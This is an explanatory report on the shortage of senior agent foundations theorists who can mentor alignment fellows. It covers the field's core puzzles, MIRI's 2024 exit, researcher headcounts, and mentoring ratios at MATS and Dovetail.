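# The shortage of senior theorists able to supervise new alignment researchers

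## What agent foundations is and what a mentor in it does

Agent foundations is theoretical research on what agents, goals, beliefs and optimisation are. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a chess program, or perhaps a future AI system far more capable than its makers. Researchers in the field hope their work will help with AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what humans want. They use mathematical logic, probability, decision theory and a good deal of philosophy, and usually produce definitions or theorems. Few people have done this work for long. Newcomers mostly learn the field from a mentor, an established researcher who guides their research. Newcomers often learn this way as fellows, meaning participants in a training programme.

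### Two research questions

One central question is how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this question with two characters. Alexei plays a video game that does not contain his mind, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to results and look for the input with the best result. Emmy lives inside the world she wants to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a full model of it in her head, and her own decision is part of what she is trying to predict. Every real agent is in Emmy's position, but the standard theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei.

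A toy puzzle, the five-and-ten problem, shows how much trouble this causes. A program with access to its own source code must take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill, and its only aim is to end up with more money. It searches for a proof of any sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x dollars, and if I take the ten I get y dollars" in which x is larger than y. If it finds one, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the sentence "if the program takes the five it gets 5 dollars, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". If P had a proof, the program would find it and take the five. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second, since in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the program can prove this about itself. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, states that whenever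 a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P. So P does have a proof, and a program with enough time to search finds it and takes the five dollars.

Every step of the program's logic is correct, so further thought does not help. The mistake is to express "what would happen if I took the other bill" as an ordinary "if" sentence. Using probability instead does not easily fix the problem. An agent certain that it will not perform action A gives A probability zero, so the usual formula for the probability of a result B given A, P(B and A)/P(A), becomes 0/0.

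Researchers also study when it is right to say that a system has a goal. *My research agenda in agent foundations* lists the problem of telling whether a machine-learning system is, or contains, an agent, since an answer could help with safety evaluations. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that an observer may credit a system with a goal when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. For each average level of success the mouse could have, they construct the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume nothing beyond that level. They then find which of these behaviours best predicts the real mouse, and how much better it predicts than a coin toss. They score each prediction by the average logarithm of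 the probability it gave to the mouse's actual move. For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction scores −0.50 and the coin toss −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice, and a mouse that moves at random gets 0.

So far the definition agrees with common sense, but it also gives 0.69 to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues defended this score because such a mouse's results with cheese are plainly no accident. For readers who disagree, they suggested giving a negative score to any behaviour that does worse than chance. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) criticises the measure more strongly. In a maze with no cheese, every behaviour scores zero, so the measure cannot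 distinguish a mouse that is hunting for cheese from one that is wandering about. That zero is deliberate. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that no system counts as directed towards something it cannot affect, and they presented this as a strength of the measure. The two sides disagree about what the word "goal" should cover, and further calculation will not settle that. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, but the empty maze alone does not support so broad a conclusion.

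### A field without a paradigm

Researchers often call agent foundations pre-paradigmatic, meaning that people in the field do not yet agree on its basic concepts, problems and standards of success. The term goes back to the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he held that a mature science forms around exemplars, which are admired solutions to important problems, such as those in Newton's *Principia*. Scientists draw on an exemplar to find new puzzles, choose ways to attack them and judge the answers. Students learn this almost without noticing, because doing textbook exercises teaches them to work with paradigms, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Before a science has an exemplar, rival schools spend much of their effort arguing over fundamentals.

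Agent foundations largely lacks a shared paradigm. *Math for AI safety* (2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine's invitation to colleagues, describes two traditions on what an agent is. In one, from economics, an agent maximises a numerical utility. In the other, from neuroscience, an agent acts to make its own predictions come true. For example, a creature that "expects" a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. Levine shows that the two share most of their mathematics, though the second also places a direct value on gaining information. Alex Altair of Dovetail, a small research group in the field, writes in *About this wiki* that the group presents its ideas as a web of linked pages partly because the field lacks a paradigm, and that most researchers would accept very few statements about the field without changes. *Theoretical Agent Foundations*, the Moonshot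 Alignment Program's guide for newcomers, warns them that they will have to piece the subject together from scattered work.

Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* maintains that researchers do agree on a rough cluster of phenomena and problems, but lack the concepts to handle them. Alex and Elizabeth point out in *Empirical vs. Mathematical Joints of Nature* that it is also unclear what a paradigm would be in a subject closer to mathematics than to science. A more pessimistic view comes from tsvibt, who has spent about a decade on the hard problems of alignment and has mentored others. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* tells newcomers that "there's no list" they can read to learn what the problems are.

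Experiments don't quickly sort good ideas from bad ones either. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, Altair finds it hard to imagine an experiment that would help, because the agents in question do not exist yet and, in Altair's view, present AI models do not show the phenomenon. Altair compares the field to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out in 1936 without laboratory work. A commenter objects at length that experiments are what tie mathematics to reality, that most elegant mathematics never finds a use, and that humans and current AI models are both available for testing a theory of agency. Another commenter defends Altair by citing Turing machines and Einstein's thought experiments, and the critic answers that such ideas became respected when somebody checked them. The critic has a point about the field's long-run prospects. But both sides accept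 that the work as now done has no experiment that can show within a week that an idea is wrong. This is the more pressing problem for a fellow, who has to rely on somebody with experience to point out the error.

### The five parts of a mentor's work

A mentor in this field chooses a problem with the fellow, teaches the background, checks technical work, judges whether a formal definition captures the intended idea, and vouches for the fellow to employers and funders. These tasks call for quite different people.

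Choosing a problem takes research taste, the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. A senior theorist can do some of the choosing in advance and in writing. *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* (Dovetail, 2025) lists projects for applicants, including extending a known theorem in information theory from one time step to many. Levine likewise ends each section with an open problem for mathematicians new to AI safety. One is to find how much longer the proof guaranteed by Löb's theorem can be than the proof it starts from. In tsvibt's view, such lists may well contain the wrong problems, since the field has not managed to state its important ones. A list also can't replace the senior theorist, or at least somebody with taste, whom a fellow needs six weeks in to judge whether a stalled problem is hard or misconceived.

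Teaching the background material is easier to delegate. Dovetail draws heavily on probability, information theory and dynamical systems, which have textbooks and plenty of people able to teach them. Written explanations of how these subjects apply to agents are harder to find, and Dovetail estimates that a newcomer needs about six weeks to understand the connection. A fellow who has just finished those six weeks could probably teach much of what they cover.

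Checking technical work requires a competent mathematician, who need not know anything about alignment. In some cases, software can now do the checking instead. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to formalize a body of theory about programs that cooperate by proving things about each other. According to Levine, the work includes software that writes the cooperation proofs automatically.

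A proof checker cannot, however, judge whether a definition captures the informal idea behind it. It would accept the five-and-ten program's reasoning. Someone has to compare the formula with the idea, think of cases such as the mouse that runs away or the maze without cheese, and then decide whether to fix the definition, accept the odd result or abandon the approach. This task depends more than any of a mentor's others on a senior theorist, who has seen many plausible definitions fail. Even so, Rajcic and Søgaard found their counterexamples while working in university departments of philosophy and computer science, and finding a counterexample likely takes less experience than knowing what to do about it.

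Vouching matters because outsiders can seldom judge the work. tsvibt argues that the most important alignment problems are hard to explain and so attract less funding, fewer jobs and fewer mentors. A fellow who has worked on one of them for a few months may have no result to show, which leaves a funder with little evidence beyond the recommendation of a researcher it already trusts. Only someone with a reputation can give that recommendation, but it takes little time if they already know the fellow's work well.

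There is no settled view on how much a mentor should steer a fellow's research. The field may be asking the wrong questions, and a fellow who adopts the mentor's assumptions also adopts the mentor's mistakes. tsvibt therefore advises mentors of motivated newcomers to be firm but abstract, like a climbing coach who tells a pupil to try a wider range of moves but doesn't choose the footholds. This would save the mentor some hours of detailed direction, but it would take almost as much judgement.

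### How a fellowship works

In most fellowships, people apply, the programme matches those it accepts to mentors, the fellows do research for about three months, and some of them stay on with an extension. A stream is a mentor, or a pair of mentors, together with the fellows assigned to them. Some programmes also employ research managers, who handle planning, progress checks and morale so that the mentor doesn't have to. A typical example is the general AI safety fellowship that Pivotal Research (2026) runs in London. It lasts nine weeks, and each fellow has about 25 peers and meets weekly with an outside mentor and separately with a research manager. Strong projects can receive up to six months of further support.

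Dovetail's fellowship is entirely theoretical and is in effect a single stream with two mentors. Its 2025 applicants filled in a form, then had a twenty-minute interview and an hour-long one about possible projects. Dovetail then paid them £200 to spend six to ten hours on a written proposal, which they defended in another hour-long interview. Most of this tests whether a person can turn a vague idea into a workable problem. Dovetail paid those it accepted at a rate of £36,000 a year for ten weeks, and extended some fellowships to a year in total. It treats the ten weeks as a long work trial, since results in this area seem to take longer than that, and asks for a write-up at the end. It accepts people ranging from strong undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers, and requires no particular knowledge beyond graduate-level mathematics because, it says, "No one is an expert in agent foundations".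 *Research Fellowship (2026)* describes the next year's round, which had the same length and pay but took only applicants living in the UK.

Larger programmes have taken theory fellows too. MATS, which started in 2021, pairs fellows with mentors across alignment and AI safety, a minority of whom are theorists. Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, brings in researchers from other disciplines.

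### MIRI's withdrawal

The early centre of the field was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, where Demski and Garrabrant wrote *Embedded Agency*. By MIRI's account, agent foundations became its focus in 2013. From 2017 to 2020 it worked mainly on more engineering-heavy research, and after some years of reconsidering, it turned to policy and public communication. MIRI (2024) said it did so because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it now wanted governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

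The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) explained that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set the team up, had grown steadily more pessimistic about its work yielding significant results in time. The leadership considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent, separately funded group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. MIRI did not fault the research and called some of it "stellar". In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee still thought the team had been "a slam dunk at the time". Abram Demski, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, reported being without a job for more than a month, with no grant yet, and asked readers for donations. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) was looking for communications specialists and governance researchers.

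The remaining work in agent foundations is scattered. Dovetail has a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder. John Wentworth and David Lorell work as a pair on the conditions under which one agent's concepts must translate into another's. Some former MIRI researchers continued independently, and a few academics, such as Levine, write on the subject. A senior theorist without staff or nearby colleagues has to do all five parts of a mentor's work or leave some undone.

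## Headcounts: how many theorists could supervise

Nobody keeps a register of agent foundations researchers, so estimates of their number have to come from lists that people drew up for other purposes, by organisation, research topic or programme. Nearly all of these lists mix beginners with people who have done the work for a decade.

### A count by organisation

The most detailed count of the wider field is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025. McAleese listed every organisation known to do technical work on AI safety and estimated its size in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount of work split among part-time staff. Each estimate was "an intuitive guess" based on the organisation's team page, LinkedIn and recent research. The list came to 70 organisations with 629 FTEs, of which 67 with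 604 FTEs were still active.

Three of the active groups work on agent foundations. CORAL, which pursues the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda, has 2 FTEs, Dovetail has 5 and Orthogonal has 1. Together they have 8 FTEs, about 1.3 per cent of the active total. The table lists another 10 at MIRI, which it marks as closed in 2024. That date applies only to MIRI's technical research, and McAleese's table of non-technical organisations lists MIRI with 5 FTEs of advocacy. Only three technical organisations in the count had closed, with 25 FTEs between them, so agent foundations accounted for two-fifths of the FTEs lost.

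Technical AI safety as a whole was meanwhile growing by 21 per cent a year, according to McAleese's fitted curve. The true rate may be higher, because McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs, for instance, are counted from 2010. McAleese agreed with a reader who remembered 2015 that the figure for that year was too high. McAleese's main estimates, about 300 technical FTEs in 2022 and 600 in 2025, imply growth of 26 per cent a year, though some of the increase comes from a more thorough search. On the same crude assumption of constant size, agent foundations had 18 FTEs in 2023 and lost more than half of them the next year, though only the direction of that change is fairly clear and its size is uncertain.

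Some neighbouring groups also do theory. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), with 4 FTEs, looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. Timaeus, with 8, applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to neural networks and also runs experiments. Vincent Conitzer's university group, also with 8, studies how several AI systems interact, largely through game theory. These 20 FTEs include people who could teach probability to a fellow or check a proof. Their experience is less useful for judging whether a definition of an agent captures the right idea, because most of them work on other questions.

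Readers found one plain mistake in McAleese's count, a duplicate entry for Apart Research, which McAleese promised to remove. Another reader noticed that the figures for past years had all risen since the 2022 survey, and inferred that McAleese tends to discover people some years after they start and that the true 2025 count was therefore 50 to 100 per cent higher. That correction would raise the figure for agent foundations from 8 FTEs to between 12 and 16. But McAleese replied that part of the rise came from a change of method, since the earlier survey had assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. The reader's correction is therefore probably too large for the field as a whole.

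The evidence of an undercount is more direct for agent foundations. The table includes several university groups and two lone researchers, Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, but it has no entry for Demski, Garrabrant, Wentworth or Lorell. McAleese's previous survey, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), had included a separate estimate for independent researchers. They matter more in agent foundations because the field has lost its main employer.

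The figure for Dovetail, by contrast, is too high as a count of mentors. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) put the group at 1 to 10 FTEs. Altair replied that it averaged 2 over the year, although the group had five people. For 2026, Dovetail planned for Altair and Alfred Harwood to lead four to six others, including fellows. If only the two leaders count, the three active organisations have 5 possible mentors instead of 8.

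### A count by research topic

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is a useful check because it sorts people by research agenda, so it includes independent researchers as well as employees. It lists eight people under agent foundations and gives no FTE estimate. Five belong to Dovetail, and the other three are Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Thane Ruthenis.

Arb lists several closely related agendas separately. It estimates 3 FTEs for Kosoy's agenda, which aims at a mathematical theory of agents that learn. It estimates 1 to 10 FTEs for natural abstractions, which Wentworth and Lorell study, and the same range for tiling agents, the study of how an agent could modify itself and still keep its goals. These estimates add up to between 5 and 23 FTEs, but they count some people twice, since Eisenstat also works on natural abstractions and Demski also works on tiling.

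Counting each person once works better, and gives 15 names across the four agendas. Another five people work on corrigibility, the study of AI systems that let humans correct them or shut them down. Much of that work uses the same ideas about agents. Including these five brings the total to 20.

Arb's reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all the topics. They left Cole Wyeth off the list of names for agent foundations, although Wyeth wrote or co-wrote four of the papers and posts they chose to represent it. Shallow Review's *Methodology* warns that a researcher's omission is not strong evidence about that person's relevance. It also says the reviewers mostly catch work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about. A theorist who has spent three years failing to find the right definition would be easy to miss, but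 could still be a good mentor.

Conference sizes suggest how many people such lists leave out. Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, runs a series of small meetings on agent foundations. Its *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* gives the size of the March 2026 meeting, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, as about 35 people. Presumably some of them were students or visitors from other subjects, and some researchers in the field did not attend. Iliad expected 150 to 200 people at its August conference, which covered all mathematical work on alignment. Most people who do theory for AI safety evidently do not specialise in agent foundations.

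### Mentor rosters in 2026

AFFINE, which ran a month-long seminar on superintelligence alignment near Prague in spring 2026, announced 12 mentors beforehand and thanked 19 afterwards. Only Demski, Kaarel Hänni, Jonas Hallgren, Linda Linsefors and a researcher called Ouro were on both lists, so the two together contain 26 people. Seven of the 12 announced mentors were missing from the second list, which suggests that announcing someone as a mentor is weak evidence that they will spend time mentoring.

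Only two of the 26, Demski and Kosoy, are among the 15 people whom Arb Research lists under agent foundations and the three areas closest to it. Wyeth, whom AFFINE announced but did not later thank, belongs with them because of those four publications. Many of the others work on different topics. Byrnes studies the brain circuits behind human social instincts, Richard Ngo, Jan Kulveit and Vojta Kovařík work on systems of many agents, and Elliott Thornley works on AI systems that would not resist being shut down. Several of the remaining mentors may have years of relevant experience that Arb missed. But AFFINE had only two full-time mentors on site, Hallgren and Ouro, and some of the others mentored by giving a talk or having a few conversations.

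The proportion is smaller still at MATS. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes its largest round so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and the only agent foundations stream it presents is Demski's. One mentor in a hundred is close to the 1.3 per cent share in McAleese's table. The autumn round, which ended on 4 December, had a separate theory track with streams on ARC's research, singular learning theory, provable security, interpretability, AI welfare and collective reasoning, but its only agent foundations stream was again Demski's.

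Kosoy, who had earlier mentored fellows at MATS, signed up as a mentor for the 2026 summer fellowship at Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt). That programme has room for only a little agent foundations work because PrincInt mostly recruits from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics. PrincInt is also running a winter fellowship in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. *Apply to the Inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* offers to help match fellows with mentors, but there is no public list of the mentors.

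Iliad has become the largest new source of demand for supervisors. It ran a three-month fellowship in the summer, jointly with PrincInt, and Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) opened applications for another from September to December. Iliad (2026) then added cohorts starting in October, November and December, arguing that timelines to powerful AI are short and people should enter the field as soon as possible. That makes five cohorts starting within seven months, all advertised as mentored research in applied mathematics for alignment. Iliad did not name the mentors when it announced the cohorts. They may include senior agent foundations theorists who appear on no other roster, but they could equally come from neighbouring fields.

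The list of projects for an earlier programme makes the second possibility more likely. For a six-week residency in January and February 2026, PIBBSS and Iliad offered 35 research directions and starred the 20 that were more developed, some of which had existing teams for a newcomer to join. The starred directions included several on the mathematics of how neural networks train, such as gradient flow, training dynamics and several methods from physics. Embedded agency and decision theory, which cover the puzzles about Emmy and the five-dollar bill, had no star. Neither did tiling or selection theorems (results about the kinds of agent that evolution or training tends to produce). A few topics close to agent foundations were starred, including universal agents and the boundaries between an agent and its surroundings. On most of the central questions, though, a newcomer would have had to start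 a line of work without a team.

Across all these rosters, Demski and Kosoy are the only agent foundations specialists whose names recur. Altair and Harwood mentor Dovetail's own fellows.

### Where MIRI's theorists and trainees went

Some of MIRI's team, which had 10 FTEs, stayed in the field after it closed. Demski is now the agent foundations mentor at MATS. Garrabrant co-authored recent work on how causes at different levels of description relate to each other, which Arb Research lists under natural abstractions. Both are still doing theory, but they no longer share an employer that could take on juniors and keep them for years.

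MIRI had also employed a younger group that worked on a more empirical version of agent foundations: Vivek Hebbar, Jeremy Gillen, Peter Barnett, James Lucassen and Thomas Kwa. Barnett moved into technical governance, the technical side of regulating AI. Kwa went to METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and was first author of its study of the length of tasks they can complete. Gillen still writes theory, on how an AI system might detect that it is pursuing a bad measure of success and shut itself down. Arb does not list Hebbar or Lucassen under any theoretical agenda.

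These departures may matter more for the supply of mentors than the break-up of the senior team, because the senior theorists can still supervise if someone pays them. The younger researchers already had some of the training that fellowships now try to provide, and by 2026 they would have been natural candidates to supervise others. Only one of the five still appears able to do so. Their current work may well be more useful than what they left, as MIRI's leaders would probably argue, but it does little to help fellows in agent foundations.

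### Working in the field, being senior and being available

Probably between 20 and 40 people work in agent foundations. The lower end is based on Arb's list of 20 names. A few of the corrigibility researchers on it are too distant from the field to count, but Wyeth, Garrabrant and others should be added. The upper end assumes the reviewers missed about as many people as they listed, and the conference of 35 makes a much larger number unlikely. The total would be lower in full-time equivalents. Dovetail, for example, had five people but 2 FTEs in 2024.

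Far fewer have led original work for years. Five people clearly meet that standard: Demski, Garrabrant, Kosoy, Wentworth, and tsvibt. Demski and Garrabrant published *Embedded Agency* in 2019, and Kosoy's research is based at CORAL, which dates from 2017. Critics were already responding to Wentworth's theory of abstractions in 2023, and tsvibt has about a decade of experience. Another ten people have a reasonable claim: Eisenstat, Lorell, Altair, Wyeth, Gillen, Thornley, Max Harms, Michael K. Cohen, Kosoy's co-author Alexander Appel, and Marcus Hutter, who has written with both Wyeth and Cohen. Some of these ten have published for only a few years, and others might not call their subject agent foundations. A fair estimate is therefore 5 to 15 senior theorists.

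Altair's case shows how much the number of potential supervisors depends on the experience required. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair compared independent work begun in early 2022 to the start of a PhD. By late 2026 that is nearly five years of research, about the length of a doctorate. A university would not usually let someone at that stage supervise doctoral students alone, but Altair leads one of the few agent foundations groups that take fellows.

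Even fewer senior theorists are available to mentor, somewhere between 2 and 8. Of the five clearest cases, only Demski and Kosoy publicly offered to take fellows in 2026. Counting Altair and Harwood as senior, which is generous, makes four. The figure of 8 assumes that Iliad, PrincInt and private arrangements supply four more, which is a guess. Even if that guess is right, one person's decision can change what a large programme offers. If Demski had taken 2026 off, MATS might have had no agent foundations stream in either its summer or autumn round.

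## Programme records: how many fellows one mentor can guide

Few senior theorists are available, so it matters how many fellows each can take. MATS has the fullest records, going back to 2022, but most of its mentors do experimental work and its figures rarely count theorists separately. Dovetail's fellowship provides the best evidence on agent foundations specifically. It is tiny, but Altair has described its first cohort frankly.

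### Fellows per mentor at MATS

The number of fellows per mentor at MATS has fallen with each cohort for which both counts are published. The earliest counts are for the first full-scale cohort, described in MATS's *Summer 2022*. Later ones include those in MATS's *Summer 2025* and in its announced plans for summer 2026.

| MATS cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
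| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 3.2 or 2.7 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The winter 2023–24 row has two values because *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) gives 20 mentors in its summary but later names 23. The count of 23 is probably better, since it comes with a full list of names. For summer 2026, MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 applicants accepted an offer, so the final ratio may be a little below the planned one.

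The ratio of fellows to mentors has fallen to a quarter of its 2022 level partly because of shared mentoring, so the number of people each mentor guides has fallen by less. In the largest group of streams in 2026, which MATS calls the megastream, each project has a primary mentor and may have co-mentors who attend meetings as needed. A fellow with three mentors adds one to the first column of the table and three to the second. Funding also contributes to the fall, because MATS has more would-be mentors than it can fund fellows for and can spread the fellows across more of them.

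Stream sizes give a better idea of how many fellows work under one mentor. In winter 2024–25 the median fellow was in a stream of three, up from two in summer 2024. MATS counted co-mentors as a single mentor here, and the winter figures were provisional.

Even these medians describe the fellow's situation better than the mentor's, because large streams contain more fellows. Suppose three mentors have one, two and six fellows. The average mentor has three, but the average fellow is in a stream of (1×1 + 2×2 + 6×6)/9, or about 4.6. In general, the average for fellows exceeds the average for mentors by the variance in stream size divided by the average for mentors.

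The number of fellows per mentor varies widely at MATS. In winter 2023–24 Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), took 10 of the 63 fellows, while the other 22 mentors averaged 2.4 each. Nanda could take so many partly because of how the stream worked. Thirty people joined a remote training phase of about a month, in which Nanda lectured and did research live in front of them. They then spent two weeks on a research sprint in pairs, and Nanda chose the ten mainly on the results. Accepted pairs continued their sprint projects, so the ten fellows had about five projects between them, all already under way. By 2026 Nanda had worked with about 60 MATS fellows.

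The 87 people who applied to mentor in winter 2024–25 expected to take 2.6 fellows each on average. This suggests that most researchers think of mentoring as guiding two or three people, but it doesn't measure capacity, since some would presumably have taken more if pressed.

### What one more fellow costs

Fellows in the winter 2023–24 cohort reported that their mentors spent a median of 2 hours a week communicating with them, and a mean of 3. For 63 fellows, the mean implies a total of 189 hours a week, or an average of just over 8 hours for each of the 23 mentors.

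That figure is too high where mentors hold group meetings, because each fellow reports the same hours. According to MATS, Abram Demski's default for his autumn 2026 stream is to meet each fellow alone for an hour a week and hold a two-hour group meeting. If there were three fellows, each would report three hours, or nine in total, but Demski would have spent five. The figure also omits the time a mentor spends reading a draft or trying to repair a proof, which fellows don't see. In theoretical work that time could easily exceed the time spent in meetings.

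Rocket and colleagues also asked mentors what they would have given up to take another fellow. For 95 per cent, the time would have come at least partly out of their own research. For 20 per cent, which is at most four or five people in a group this small, it would have come out of the time they gave their other fellows. So at roughly three fellows each, most mentors could have taken another without giving the others less time, but they would have had to do less of their own research. That loss matters more in agent foundations, where 5 to 15 senior theorists do much of the original work.

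The help a fellow gets from an hour of mentoring can also vary widely. In the summer 2023 cohort, about half the fellows had a mentor who discussed only the broad lines of the project, and the other half had one who went into the details. Mentors also fell into two groups by how much time they gave, but those who gave more time were not especially likely to discuss details. The ratio counts fellows as fully supervised even when their mentors' involvement is limited. One fellow in the following winter reported that their mentor knew the project only in outline, and that another fellow and a member of staff had made up for this. A different fellow worked mostly alone, with a remote mentor who towards the end called once a week for 20 to 30 minutes.

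The official minimum has not risen since. For summer 2026, MATS told fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus more frequent written messages. Theory mentors offer about the same or somewhat more. Fellows at ARC get at least an hour, and two or three hours is not uncommon. One mentor who studies multi-agent systems comes in about two days a week and is free for discussion then.

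Ratios by cohort also leave out the fellows who stay on. When Rocket and colleagues wrote, 36 of the 63 fellows in the winter 2023–24 cohort had won a place in the extension, which ran for nearly four months. Extensions now last 6 to 12 months, and MATS accepts about 80 per cent of those who apply. The summer 2026 cohort finished in August, and MATS (2026) scheduled the next to begin on 28 September. A mentor who took three new fellows each time, and kept two from the summer, would have had five in October. Mentors meet extension fellows less often, so these five would take less work than five new fellows, but more than the three included in a cohort ratio.

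### How research managers save time

MATS has tried to reduce the time mentors spend on each fellow by giving part of their job to its own staff. It first did this through Scholar Support, which offered optional one-to-one sessions on planning, productivity and careers. The staff did not usually meet the mentors. Two fellows with the same mentor could also see different staff members, so nobody was well placed to notice if both had the same problem.

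In autumn 2023 MATS tried another arrangement with one mentor, Ethan Perez. A research manager held a compulsory weekly meeting with each of Perez's fellows and asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, and whether the fellow needed more computing power or had feedback for Perez. The manager summarised the answers in a weekly report, so Perez knew before the next meeting who was stuck and on what. Perez found that the notes gave him "almost all of the value" of his individual check-ins. MATS used the system for most of the next cohort, and by summer 2026 research managers were meeting most fellows and mentors every week.

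A research manager saves time and can also hear things that fellows won't tell a mentor. Mentors help decide who gets an extension and sometimes speak to funders, so fellows have a reason to hide difficulties from them. One mentor reported learning through the manager about small problems and dissatisfactions that would otherwise have surfaced much later or not at all.

The measured time savings from research managers were modest. Over the ten weeks of winter 2023–24, the median mentor gained 4 productive hours and the mean was 8.9. One more fellow would have taken 20 hours of contact at the median rate, or 30 at the mean, so a research manager freed roughly a fifth to a third of the time needed for another fellow. Some of the help added to mentors' work, as when one mentor replaced group meetings with individual ones after the manager passed on what the fellows preferred.

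Yet the median mentor also reported accomplishing 10 per cent more because of the research manager. Four hours is 1 per cent of ten full working weeks, and perhaps 5 per cent of the time an average mentor spent with fellows. Earlier warning of trouble could explain some of the gap, since an hour is worth several times as much when mentors spend it on the right problem. But Rocket and colleagues regarded the two questions as functionally similar, so the gap also reflects how loosely people answer such questions.

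Theorists may gain less than these averages. A research manager can find out that a fellow has made no progress for two weeks, but a fellow who is steadily proving theorems about a bad definition will report that the work is going well. Even in the mostly experimental cohort of 2023–24, 40 per cent of the mentors who had a research manager suggested that the manager could use more research experience.

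### Whether fellows learn less in larger streams

Fellows rated their mentors about the same whether each mentor had more fellows or fewer. The average was 8.0 out of 10 in summer 2023, when each mentor had four fellows, and 8.1 the following winter, when each had about three. Mentors' ratings of fellows also changed little. MATS (2026) found averages between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of the four cohorts before summer 2026, although the median fellow's stream grew from two fellows to three between the first and second of those cohorts.

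This is weak evidence that stream size doesn't matter. Rather than assigning fellows at random, MATS gave places to the mentors it judged would make best use of them, and it might give an experienced mentor a fourth fellow before giving a newer one a first. Large streams therefore tend to have better mentors, which could hide any harm from crowding. The marks are also imprecise. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, but 60 to 70 per cent of the variation reflected one overall impression, because a mentor who likes a fellow's work tends to give high marks for all four. Also, if mentors judge fellows by what they have come to expect from a ten-week programme, the average will stay near 7 even if the quality of the training changes.

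MATS found in a survey of alumni that the less valuable mentors generally had very little time for their fellows or less experience of mentoring. This fits common sense better than the flat averages do, though a fellow whose project went badly may also remember the mentor as absent.

Careers after the programme are no better a measure of supervision. In MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, 123 alumni mostly credited the programme with giving them connections and a stronger CV, and less often with developing their skills directly. They had volunteered to answer, and MATS warns that more successful alumni tend to do so. Someone can get a good job after a crowded stream without gaining much research taste. To separate gains in research taste from better job prospects, MATS would need to randomly vary stream sizes and have outsiders judge the fellows' independent work some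 years later.

### Dovetail's first cohort

Alex Altair announced a fellowship in agent foundations in September 2024, having already led a project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme for newcomers. Altair wanted to find out whether leading other people was a good use of time. Fourteen people applied, four had interviews and three got places. A collaborator from the earlier project brought the number of fellows to four. Altair turned some applicants away because their mathematics was too weak, and others because it was so advanced that Altair could not have helped them.

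The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that makes many small grants in AI safety, provided $60,000. By mid-February 2025 about $24,000 had gone to the fellows at $25 an hour, which paid for roughly 1,000 hours of work, or around 19 hours a week each over three months. Altair was therefore supervising about as many hours of work as two full-time researchers would do.

Even so, Altair could not keep up with the technical content of four separate projects, including those Altair had proposed. The fellows had chosen what interested them most. The topics of their public talks, announced by Dovetail, included selection theorems and the building blocks of an agent's concepts. Their weekly group meetings were mainly check-ins and too brief for anyone to follow the others' mathematics. This reduced collaboration and made Altair less useful to each of them. In hindsight, Altair thought that some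 fellows would have been just as happy on a different project and that they could have been grouped. Altair also wished the fellows had presented their work to each other after the first few weeks.

The fellows spent most of the three months learning the background, as different participants had at AI Safety Camp. They wrote four explanatory posts, two posts with small original results and two opinion posts, but no papers. Altair said this was because useful progress in agent foundations takes longer than three months. In an experimental project, a newcomer can form a hypothesis, train a small model and analyse the results within that time, and often get a paper out of it even when the result is a surprise. Altair extended the fellowship by about four months to give the group time for research.

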